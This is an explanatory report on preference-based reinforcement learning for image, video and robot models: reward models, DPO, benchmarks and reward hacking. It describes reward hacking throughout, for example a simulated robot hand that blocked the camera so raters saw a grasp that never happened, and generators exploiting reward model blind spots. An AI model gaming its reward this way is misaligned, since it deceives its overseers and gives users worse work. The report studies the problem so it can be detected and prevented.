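# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Image, Video, Audio and Robot Models, and the Risk of Reward Hacking

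## How preference training works and what reward hacking means

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a model on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use these methods where they can recognise good work but cannot write down a rule for it, such as a picture that fits its caption and looks right, a voice that sounds natural, or a robot arm that folds a shirt without crumpling it. People see two outputs and pick one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted approval. Developers now apply these methods to chatbots, to generators of images, video, speech and music, to models that answer questions about pictures, and to robots. Their characteristic weakness is reward hacking, in which the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model overrates, so predicted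 approval rises while the outputs get worse.

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other hand-written measure of success. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and marked which was better, called them equally good, or said they could not tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict reward from these choices, and the agent learned from the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips. With 700 choices, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900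 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure that the paper on the same work leaves out. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved because they had only one flat view of the scene. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

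The paper also reports a failure with a different cause. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to endless rallies. A program with access to the real game score made the choices in that experiment, so no human was fooled. The choices were correct, but they came from early, clumsy play, and a predictor fitted to them captured only part of what mattered once the play had changed. Gathering new comparisons during training is a good remedy for this problem, but it would not have helped with the hand, because people would have mistakenly approved each new clip from the same camera.

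The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives probabilities to outputs or actions. A *comparison* records that a person, or nowadays often another model, preferred one output to another for the same prompt or task. The *reward model* is the predictor trained on these comparisons. Training maximises the *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality people want. Christiano and colleagues' agents started by acting at random, but an image generator or a robot model can usually do its job before preference training begins. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from that point, called the *reference model*, and compare the policy with it to measure how far training has moved the policy.

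### From choices to a score

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 with the same logic as chess ratings. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model put A ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B.

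Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, because people mis-click at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption caps every predicted preference at 95%.

In this formula, predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to every output for a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 7 carries no information by itself. The size of a gap reflects how reliably people choose one output over the other, not how much better that output is. Suppose 88 out of 100 raters prefer the slightly warmer colours of one image, which gives a gap of 2. Suppose another image has a mangled hand, but so few raters notice it that only 60 out of 100 choose the intact version, which gives a gap of 0.4. A reward model that fits both results perfectly will give five times as much extra reward for warmer colours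 as for an intact hand.

### From a score to a trained model

Training could simply maximise the score. In practice developers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the expected reward. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward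 model is accurate only near the kind of output it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers. Several algorithms can optimize this objective, including GRPO, which scores a group of outputs for one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

The objective has an exact solution, and most of what goes wrong later is easier to understand with it in hand. The best possible policy takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

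$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the higher-reward output 62% of the time, a mild preference. The table shows how the optimal policy divides probability between these outputs, assuming they are the only two possible.

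| β | Odds for the higher-scoring output | Its share of outputs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.65 |

At β = 1 the policy chooses the higher-scoring output 62% of the time, matching the split among the raters, but at β = 0.1 it chooses that output almost every time. This happens whether the reward gap of 0.5 reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

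Rare outputs make this worse. Suppose the reference model produces a certain type of image once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above everything else. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces it 69% of the time. A real training run may stop well short of that optimum, but an error that raters would probably not see in a thousand samples can still come to dominate the model's output.

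### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward appears in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every output the model could possibly produce. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is identical for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons then means minimising

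$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function of the Bradley–Terry model, y_w the output that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, with the most weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make a language model degenerate. There is no reward model to fit first and no need to generate new outputs during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts the simplicity and stability that result as the method's main attractions. The loss does require the probability of a complete output. Diffusion and flow models, the generators that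 turn random noise into an image or a video in many small steps, do not supply that number directly, so DPO for them depends on approximations.

DPO has a proxy reward, the log-ratio inside its loss, which inherits any errors in the comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), cites experiments in which DPO and related methods deteriorated once the policy had moved far from the reference, much as training with a reward model does. In some cases this happened before the first pass through the data was complete.

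### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) provided the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a true reward and a proxy reward form a *hackable* pair if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns a proxy reward of 1 but is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 but is worth 2. The proxy prefers the plan the owner values less, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never ranks two of the robot's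 fixed plans in the opposite order from the owner, so the omission is harmless.

This proxy stays harmless only if the robot cannot randomise. A policy that cleans only the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a set of policies includes all the small variations in probability around some policy, a proxy that can never mislead must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does or be indifferent between them. Useful safe proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected, but a neural network with continuously adjustable probabilities can represent infinitely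 many policies.

By this theorem's standard, practically every learned reward is hackable, so calling a reward model hackable does not distinguish a good one from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. The definition even counts reversals that no training run would find, such as one involving a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change.

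Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a more practical threshold. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, which makes it reasonable to optimise. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict. Suppose an image generator satisfies its users 50% of the time before training, 70% midway and 60% at the end, while the proxy rises throughout. The drop from 70% to 60% shows that the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense. If the end point also maximises the proxy, the proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because users are still better off than before training. That definition is the relevant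 one for deciding whether to train at all, but it is too lenient for deciding which checkpoint to release.

Most people who train generators use "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean that a model gains proxy reward by producing outputs that are worse by the intended standard. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained an image generator on an object detector's score, the score rose steadily while measures of aesthetic quality and human preference fell.

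Over-optimisation is closely related to reward hacking. It is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, and it usually appears as a hump when researchers plot quality against KL divergence. Reward hacking refers to how outputs get their scores, and it can begin well before that stage. For example, a few images in every hundred may already get their scores from a glossy artefact while the average image is still improving.

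Other failures don't involve exploiting the reward. Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to pass the first level of the Atari game Q*bert from human choices, and they suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Poor performance with a low proxy reward is an ordinary training failure, and reward hacking is worth suspecting only if the proxy reward has gone up.

Reward hacking can also occur without a learned reward. In an often-cited example that Skalse and colleagues repeat, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track, because the game awarded enough points for doing so. The definition of reward hacking covers this case too. Someone can fix such a scoring rule by finding the clause that awards points for bonus items and deleting it. A learned reward is harder to fix because its errors are encoded in a large network's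 parameters. These errors mostly affect inputs for which nobody collected comparisons, and they may go unnoticed until a policy exploits them.

### What a single score leaves out

Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why such errors always exist. A person judging a picture considers many things at once, including whether it matches the request, whether the anatomy and lighting are right, and whether it is pleasant to look at. The reward model must reduce these judgements to one number, so outputs that differ in ways people care about can get the same score. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards whichever of these equally scored outputs is easiest to produce. The third factor in their account is co-adaptation, in which repeatedly updating the reward model and the policy together leads them to settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

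Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible structural defect. The object detector they had used as a reward gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. Training a generator on that score would not discourage the defect in those cases.

Compression is harmful only when it gives outputs of unequal quality the same score or ranks them in the wrong order. Even a perfect judge would give two equally good pictures the same score. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward for one output. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, so only differences in the gap between two outputs have a fixed meaning. The hypothesis is best treated as a way of organising many separate observations. It does not predict how soon a particular reward will fail or which defect will appear first.

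### Two meanings of "multimodal"

The word *multimodal* has two unrelated meanings in this research. It usually describes a model that handles several kinds of data, or *modalities*, such as text, images, sound and robot actions, and this report is about those models. In statistics, a multimodal distribution is one with several peaks, or modes. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the statistical sense. For example, a robot can grasp a cup from either side, and a policy that does each about half the time has two peaks.

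The statistical meaning matters because reinforcement learning tends to remove peaks. One of Longhini and colleagues' simulated tasks has 24 ways to succeed. Before reinforcement learning, the policy was reliable at 20 of them and had an overall success rate of 94%. Four standard reinforcement learning methods raised that rate to between 98% and 100%, but left the policy with between one and about six of the 24 ways. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the surviving routes were the shorter ones. A slightly shorter route earns slightly more reward, and a weak penalty for drift magnifies that advantage, as in the 148-to-1 example.

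Several recent analyses trace the loss of diversity to the objective itself, so better optimisation would not fix it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, with a small β, the ideal policy already concentrates its probability on a narrow set of outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL term as only a counterweight that has to be tuned. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. The ideal policy in that case would keep all the reference model's valid outputs in their original proportions, but a real network may be unable to represent it, and lowering β then pushes training towards a handful of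 valid outputs.

Peaks in a model's output distribution can also disappear when training uses no reward. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a robot that learned only by imitation to push a T-shaped block into place. Every training batch contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise demonstrations, but in all ten training runs the robot ended up pushing almost exclusively in one direction, which differed from run to run.

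Diversity collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs towards a few types, is reward hacking only when those types survive because of an error in the score. Longhini and colleagues' robots really did succeed more often, and a factory might be content with a single reliable route. Narrowing is still a loss for someone who asks an image generator for four versions of a scene and gets the same picture four times, even if the picture is good.

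## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

The choice of which outputs to compare, whom to ask and what to ask them can introduce errors into a reward model, which training later exploits. For image generators, judges usually see a prompt and two finished pictures. For video generators they see two clips, and for robots they see recordings of two attempts at the same task. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 16,000 prompts to 12 video generators to produce 108,000 clips. They paired clips from different generators to make 182,000 comparisons, and trained a reward model called VideoReward on the judges' verdicts.

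Professional annotators supplied those verdicts, but users of a public service can also supply them. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of HPSv3, an image reward model from 2025, include choices by users of the image service Midjourney. Such users judge images generated from their own prompts, while annotators judge images generated from other people's. However, annotators can follow common instructions. Those who worked on *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a manual with more than ten examples for each judgement, and the paper reports about 89% consistency on yes-or-no questions.

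A model can also judge outputs. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, built UnifiedReward, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) that can compare two outputs or score one. To make comparisons for DPO, a generator produced ten outputs for a prompt, and UnifiedReward picked a winner in each of five pairs. It then scored all ten separately, and the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser became the training pair. DPO doesn't need a reward model, but here one supplies the comparisons, so its errors can still affect the generator.

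The simplest question to ask annotators is which output is better overall. It is quick to answer but doesn't reveal whether a clip won because it was sharp or because it matched the prompt. Liu and colleagues had annotators compare each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, with ties allowed on each. The same annotators also scored every clip from 1 to 5, so the team could fit one reward model to the comparisons and another to the scores. The comparison model was consistently more accurate as the training set grew. Annotators could still tell apart clips they had given the same score.

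### Learning from ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a tie, so developers who use it normally drop tied pairs. A reward model trained this way still has to score such pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that theirs often put a sizeable gap between two clips that annotators considered equal. At a low β, training would magnify that gap, as in the 148-to-1 example. VideoReward therefore uses a version of the formula that gives ties a probability of their own:

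$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

The probability that B wins is the first expression with A and B swapped. The number θ sets how common ties are, and θ = 1 brings back the ordinary formula. Liu and colleagues set it to 5. (Their paper prints θ on A's score in the expression for A's win, which must be a misprint, because the three probabilities then fail to add up to one.) The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. With θ = 5, the formula gives these rounded probabilities:

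| A's score minus B's | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

When the annotator calls a tie, the loss is 0.41 if the two scores are equal and 0.97 if they are two points apart, so each tie pulls the scores together. A clear win pushes them further apart than before, because the winner needs a lead of about 1.6 points before its predicted chance of winning reaches one half. On pairs held out from training, score gaps clustered near zero for ties and stayed large for decisive wins.

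Separate questions help only if the reward model keeps the answers separate. A common design reads all the scores from the last position in the model's input, after both the video and the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the same video can then get a different visual-quality score when the prompt changes. VideoReward reads the visual-quality and motion-quality scores from markers placed between the video and the prompt. Each position in the model can use only the input before it, so the prompt cannot affect those two scores. The marker for text alignment comes after the prompt.

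### Five designs and a sixth

The best-known early reward models for images, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, all date from 2023. They build on encoders such as CLIP, networks that turn a picture and a caption into lists of numbers that are similar when the two match. They are small and quick, and researchers still use them as automatic measures of image quality, but they are poor at recognizing what a picture shows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by pairing one picture with a correct and an incorrect caption. When both captions named the same things in different arrangements, the three models chose correctly 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a test of where objects are in the picture, they did no better than chance.

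Later designs start from a vision-language model, which already encodes far more information about pictures. The usual method, used by HPSv3, attaches a *scalar head*, a small layer that outputs one number instead of text, and trains the whole model on comparisons. A simpler method adds no layer. It asks the model "Is this a good image of [prompt]?" and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with the vision-language model it was built from, which had no preference training and was scored by the "yes" method. Preference training raised accuracy on human preferences between images from 57% to 67%, but lowered accuracy on the rearranged captions, which test whether the model can check a picture against a prompt, from 83% to 67%.

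Su and colleagues also trained a smaller vision-language model both ways. Training the "yes" probability preserved most of the model's visual understanding but made it about two percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences than training a scalar head. They suggest that this method constrains what the model can learn. Their loss may also contribute, since it puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. That difference can't exceed 1, so the model can never predict more than a 73% chance that one output is preferred over another.

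VisionReward replaces the single judgement with a checklist. A vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, or 64 about a video, such as whether the movement is smooth. The score is a weighted sum,

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,a_i$$

where a_i is 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The weights w_i come from logistic regression on human comparisons, which is the Bradley–Terry fit with these answers as the only inputs. A developer can read off which questions made an output win. Fitting so few weights also takes few comparisons: Xu and colleagues used 1,795 pairs for video. The expensive part is teaching the model to answer the questions, for which annotators gave about five million yes-or-no answers.

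When scores are summed, several minor improvements can outweigh one serious fault. Xu and colleagues therefore select only DPO pairs in which the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension of the checklist. This rule discards pairs whose winner is better overall but worse on some dimension, which are the pairs most likely to teach a model to accept a serious fault in return for minor improvements.

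Unlike specialised reward models, UnifiedReward judges generated images, generated videos, and answers to questions about images and videos. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained it on about 236,000 examples from existing datasets, and it gives its verdicts in words. The case for training one model on all these tasks is that the skills overlap. A version trained only to judge answers about images chose between generated images with 62% accuracy, up from 53% before training and close to the 64% of a version trained on generated images. The full UnifiedReward reached 71%.

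To check whether longer training explained the gain, Wang, Zang and colleagues trained the single-task version for as many steps as the full model. Its accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. They conclude that the gain does not come from more data or longer training alone, but the control supports only the claim about longer training, because the single-task version repeated its own examples while the full model saw new ones throughout. Mixing tasks can also lower accuracy on a task with relatively few examples. With generated video held at 10,000 examples, accuracy on video fell from 71.5% to 69.8% as the other three tasks grew from 10,000 to 30,000 examples each.

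DiT-Reward builds a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with about eight billion parameters. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a network able to draw a coherent scene must contain information about what makes one coherent. The reward model compresses the picture into the generator's internal format and adds a little noise, because the generator was trained on noisy inputs. It then averages the activity of four of the generator's 38 layers over the whole picture, and a small network converts the result into a score. Training uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss. If the policy uses the same internal format, the reward model can score its output before the final picture exists. Scoring this way took 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3.

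Yang and colleagues give the following accuracies, in percent, on four sets of human comparisons. DiT-Reward and HPSv3 learned from the same data.

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

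DiT-Reward beats HPSv3 by less than two points on every test set, and by only 0.2 points on two of them. PickScore still scores highest on its own test set. On HPDv3, which contains images from more recent generators, the three models from 2023 trail by at least 11 points.

Newer reward models generate more text before giving a judgment. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds long written reasoning to UnifiedReward, and *RubricRM* (2026) uses criteria suited to the task instead of VisionReward's fixed checklist.

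### Errors that enter with the data

Published agreement figures can understate how much annotators disagree. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) had three professional annotators rate each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale. They then removed pairs if the ratings were far apart, the average was close to the middle or the vote was tied. About half the pairs remained, and the annotators agreed on those 95.6% of the time. A benchmark can exclude the other half, but a reward model still has to score outputs like those because the policy keeps producing them during training.

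This disagreement comes partly from carelessness and partly from real differences in taste. A single score cannot represent two groups who want different things, so it ends up as a compromise weighted towards the larger group. *Omni-Reward* tries to address this with reward models that take a free-text criterion along with the outputs, which can be text, images, video, audio or 3D objects.

Comparisons also go out of date. VideoScore, a 2024 reward model, was trained on the short, low-resolution clips of its time. Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 71.7% on two-second clips from older generators and 50.2%, about chance, on clips from newer ones. They suggest that such reward models give too much weight to glitches that newer generators have mostly stopped producing, and miss fine detail and longer movements. VideoReward scored 72.9% and 73.6% on the same two tests. Its training set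 includes clips from six older and six newer generators, with most of the pairs coming from the newer ones.

Xu and colleagues report that VisionReward reached 72.1% accuracy on their own test of generated videos, compared with 62.5% for the next best model. But the test videos came from the same three generators as the synthetic videos in VisionReward's training data. On the newer clips in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, VisionReward reached 67.6%, six points behind VideoReward.

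A reward model can also learn features that accompany quality but don't constitute it. The two images in an ordinary comparison differ in style, flaws and content, so a model can often predict the winner from its general look without checking the prompt. Su and colleagues attribute the damage to HPSv3's visual understanding to this shortcut, and add that more data of the same kind does not help, since HPSv3 learned from over a million pairs. Their method, *CrossPairs*, mixes in comparisons between a correct and an incorrect prompt for the same image, so the model cannot pick the winner by how good the image looks. They make these pairs from existing question-and-answer datasets without new annotation.

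Models used as judges without preference training have similar biases. Hu and colleagues studied answers to visual problems in which the reasoning may include sketches as well as text. The judging models agreed with people 28 to 49 percentage points more often when the better answer contained an image than when it contained only text. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by adding images that don't help solve the problem.

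Narrow coverage is the hardest of these problems to notice. Hu and colleagues found that judges agreed with people up to 12 points more often when the two outputs came from different models than when both came from the same one. Different generators have recognisable strengths, so a judge can gain accuracy by learning which generator tends to win. This does not help in reinforcement learning, where methods such as GRPO compare outputs from a single policy. Pairs like VideoReward's, which always come from two different generators, are convenient to collect but leave out the same-model comparisons that training depends on.

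### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons not used to train it. This accuracy is a weak guide to how the reward model's scores will behave under optimisation. It depends only on which output in each pair scores higher, while the policy's training also depends on the size of the gap. The test set is also limited to outputs that existed when it was collected, and optimisation produces new ones.

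Rare errors are hard to catch with a test set. In the earlier example, an image type appears once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model scores it one point too high. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 images, and if they come from the same generator, there is an 82% chance that none is of this type. The reward model could then score perfectly on the test, even though the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would produce that type 69% of the time.

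Benchmark accuracy is a better predictor of results from *best-of-N* selection, which samples N outputs from an unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 difficult comparisons for each of four tasks, including image generation and editing. When Hu and colleagues used different reward models for best-of-N, accuracy on this benchmark correlated strongly with results on four other benchmarks. However, best-of-N optimizes the score only weakly. With 16 candidates, the rare image type would appear for about one prompt in 625, so its inflated score would hardly matter.

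For reinforcement learning, the clearest test of this question comes from text models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N performance well. For reinforcement learning, a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results, and factors specific to each training run also mattered. The paper recommends applying the recipe behind a high-ranking reward model in one's own set-up instead of downloading the finished model.

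Evidence from image generators supports this, though it comes from only a few training runs. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large once against DiT-Reward and once against HPSv3, with otherwise matching settings. GPT-5 rated the images out of ten at 18 points during training. The average was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, against 7.29 for the untrained generator. By this measure, HPSv3 made the generator slightly worse on average, even though it was within two points of DiT-Reward on every preference benchmark. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also favoured DiT-Reward but rated both trained versions above the original. The more accurate reward model produced better images but did not obviously delay reward hacking, which became visible after roughly 1,000 steps under both rewards.

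Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward, too, may keep giving high scores while people see a marked fall in quality. They attribute this risk to the reward being differentiable, meaning an algorithm can calculate which small changes to a video would raise its score. Differentiability cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues trained with a form of GRPO, which uses only the scores themselves, and their training still ended in reward hacking.

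A benchmark that tests a specific skill may predict more than one that tests general preference. Su and colleagues' reward model, trained on data that included CrossPairs, did better on their tests of visual understanding. Reinforcement learning with this model then improved results on GenEval by an average of 5.5% compared with other reward models. GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions. The extra data had targeted this skill, so the gain is weaker evidence that the images were better in other ways.

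Many other reports of success after training are based on weaker evidence. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained image generators on UnifiedReward's outputs and measured the improvement with PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, which are themselves reward models trained on similar comparisons. Hong and colleagues found that optimising one reward tends to raise other scores with related biases and lower those that measure something different, so agreement among similar reward models does not independently confirm an improvement.

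Judging models have improved quickly. In early 2025, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad) tested vision-language models on 5,211 comparisons of answers to prompts with images, and the best reached 72% accuracy. On the image-generation part of its successor, by Hu and colleagues, ImageReward scored 54.0%, GPT-4o 60.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%. These figures understate accuracy on ordinary pairs, because Hu and colleagues had first removed pairs on which nine judging models almost all agreed. By August 2026, RubricRM had reached 72.0% on the same part with nine billion parameters, making it small enough to run many times during training. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes 2,251 comparisons of edited images designed to resemble those a reward model evaluates during reinforcement learning.

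## Training image and video generators against the reward

A reward model scores finished images and videos, but a generator makes each one in dozens of small steps. Training must use that single score to update the network that carried out every step. The four main families of methods for doing this differ in what they require of the reward, how many new samples the generator must produce during training, and possibly how quickly they lead to reward hacking.

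Most recent image and video generators are flow models. During a flow model's original training, developers mix a clean image x₀ with pure noise x₁:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

At t = 1 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 0 it is the clean image. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the *velocity* x₁ − x₀, which points from the image to the noise. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8 in the clean image and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.5 its value is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2, so subtracting half the velocity recovers the clean value, 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Many clean images could have produced the same mixture, and the network can only predict the average velocity over all of them. A generator therefore starts from pure noise and takes many short steps (40 by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium), predicting the velocity again at each one.

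### Denoising as a series of decisions

DDPO, a 2023 method by Black, Janner and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the time t and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly less noisy image, and the policy is the probability that the generator gives to that image in that state. Only the last step earns a reward, which is the reward model's score for the finished image.

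This makes image generation a standard reinforcement learning problem, with the usual difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps. Early steps settle the layout and late steps the fine detail, but the score comes only at the end and doesn't show how much each step contributed. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys a field that has produced more than 200 papers since mid-2025. Many of the methods it describes try to divide the credit among steps more accurately.

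### Passing gradients through the reward

ReFL and DRaFT, both from 2023, take advantage of the fact that most reward models are differentiable. If θ stands for the generator's parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is the effect of each pixel on the score, and the second is the effect of the parameters on each pixel. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 colour values, so a single picture yields a very detailed correction. The generator can learn from it without first producing a better image by chance.

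The second factor takes a lot of computing resources because the calculation has to run backwards through the denoising steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that memory use and exploding gradients confine these methods to the last, low-noise steps. Video makes the memory problem worse. The reward must also be differentiable, so it can't be a program that counts the giraffes in a picture and checks the total against the prompt.

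### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods need only the score. They generate images with some randomness, then make the steps that led to high scores more probable and the steps that led to low scores less so:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

Here c is the prompt, and x_{t−1} is the image one step after x_t. DDPO and a similar method, DPOK (also 2023), introduced this approach on a small scale. DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt, and DDPO used at most 398 prompts. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 1.5 million prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.

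Using raw scores would reinforce an image merely because its prompt was easy. DDPO corrected for this by keeping a running average score for each prompt, which is impractical with millions of prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the average of each training batch instead, and that average mixes easy prompts with hard ones. GRPO avoids both problems by generating a group of G images for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. The *advantage* of image i is

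$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

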